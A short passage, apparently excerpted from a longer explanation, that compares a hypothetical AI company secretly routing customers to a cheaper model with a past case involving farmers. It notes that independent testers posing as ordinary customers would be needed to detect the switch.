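An AI company could do something similar if it advertised a model's average benchmark score but sent some customers' requests to a cheaper model. The customers might find this as hard to prove as the farmers did. Independent testers would have to buy the service as ordinary customers do and check the answers to detect it.
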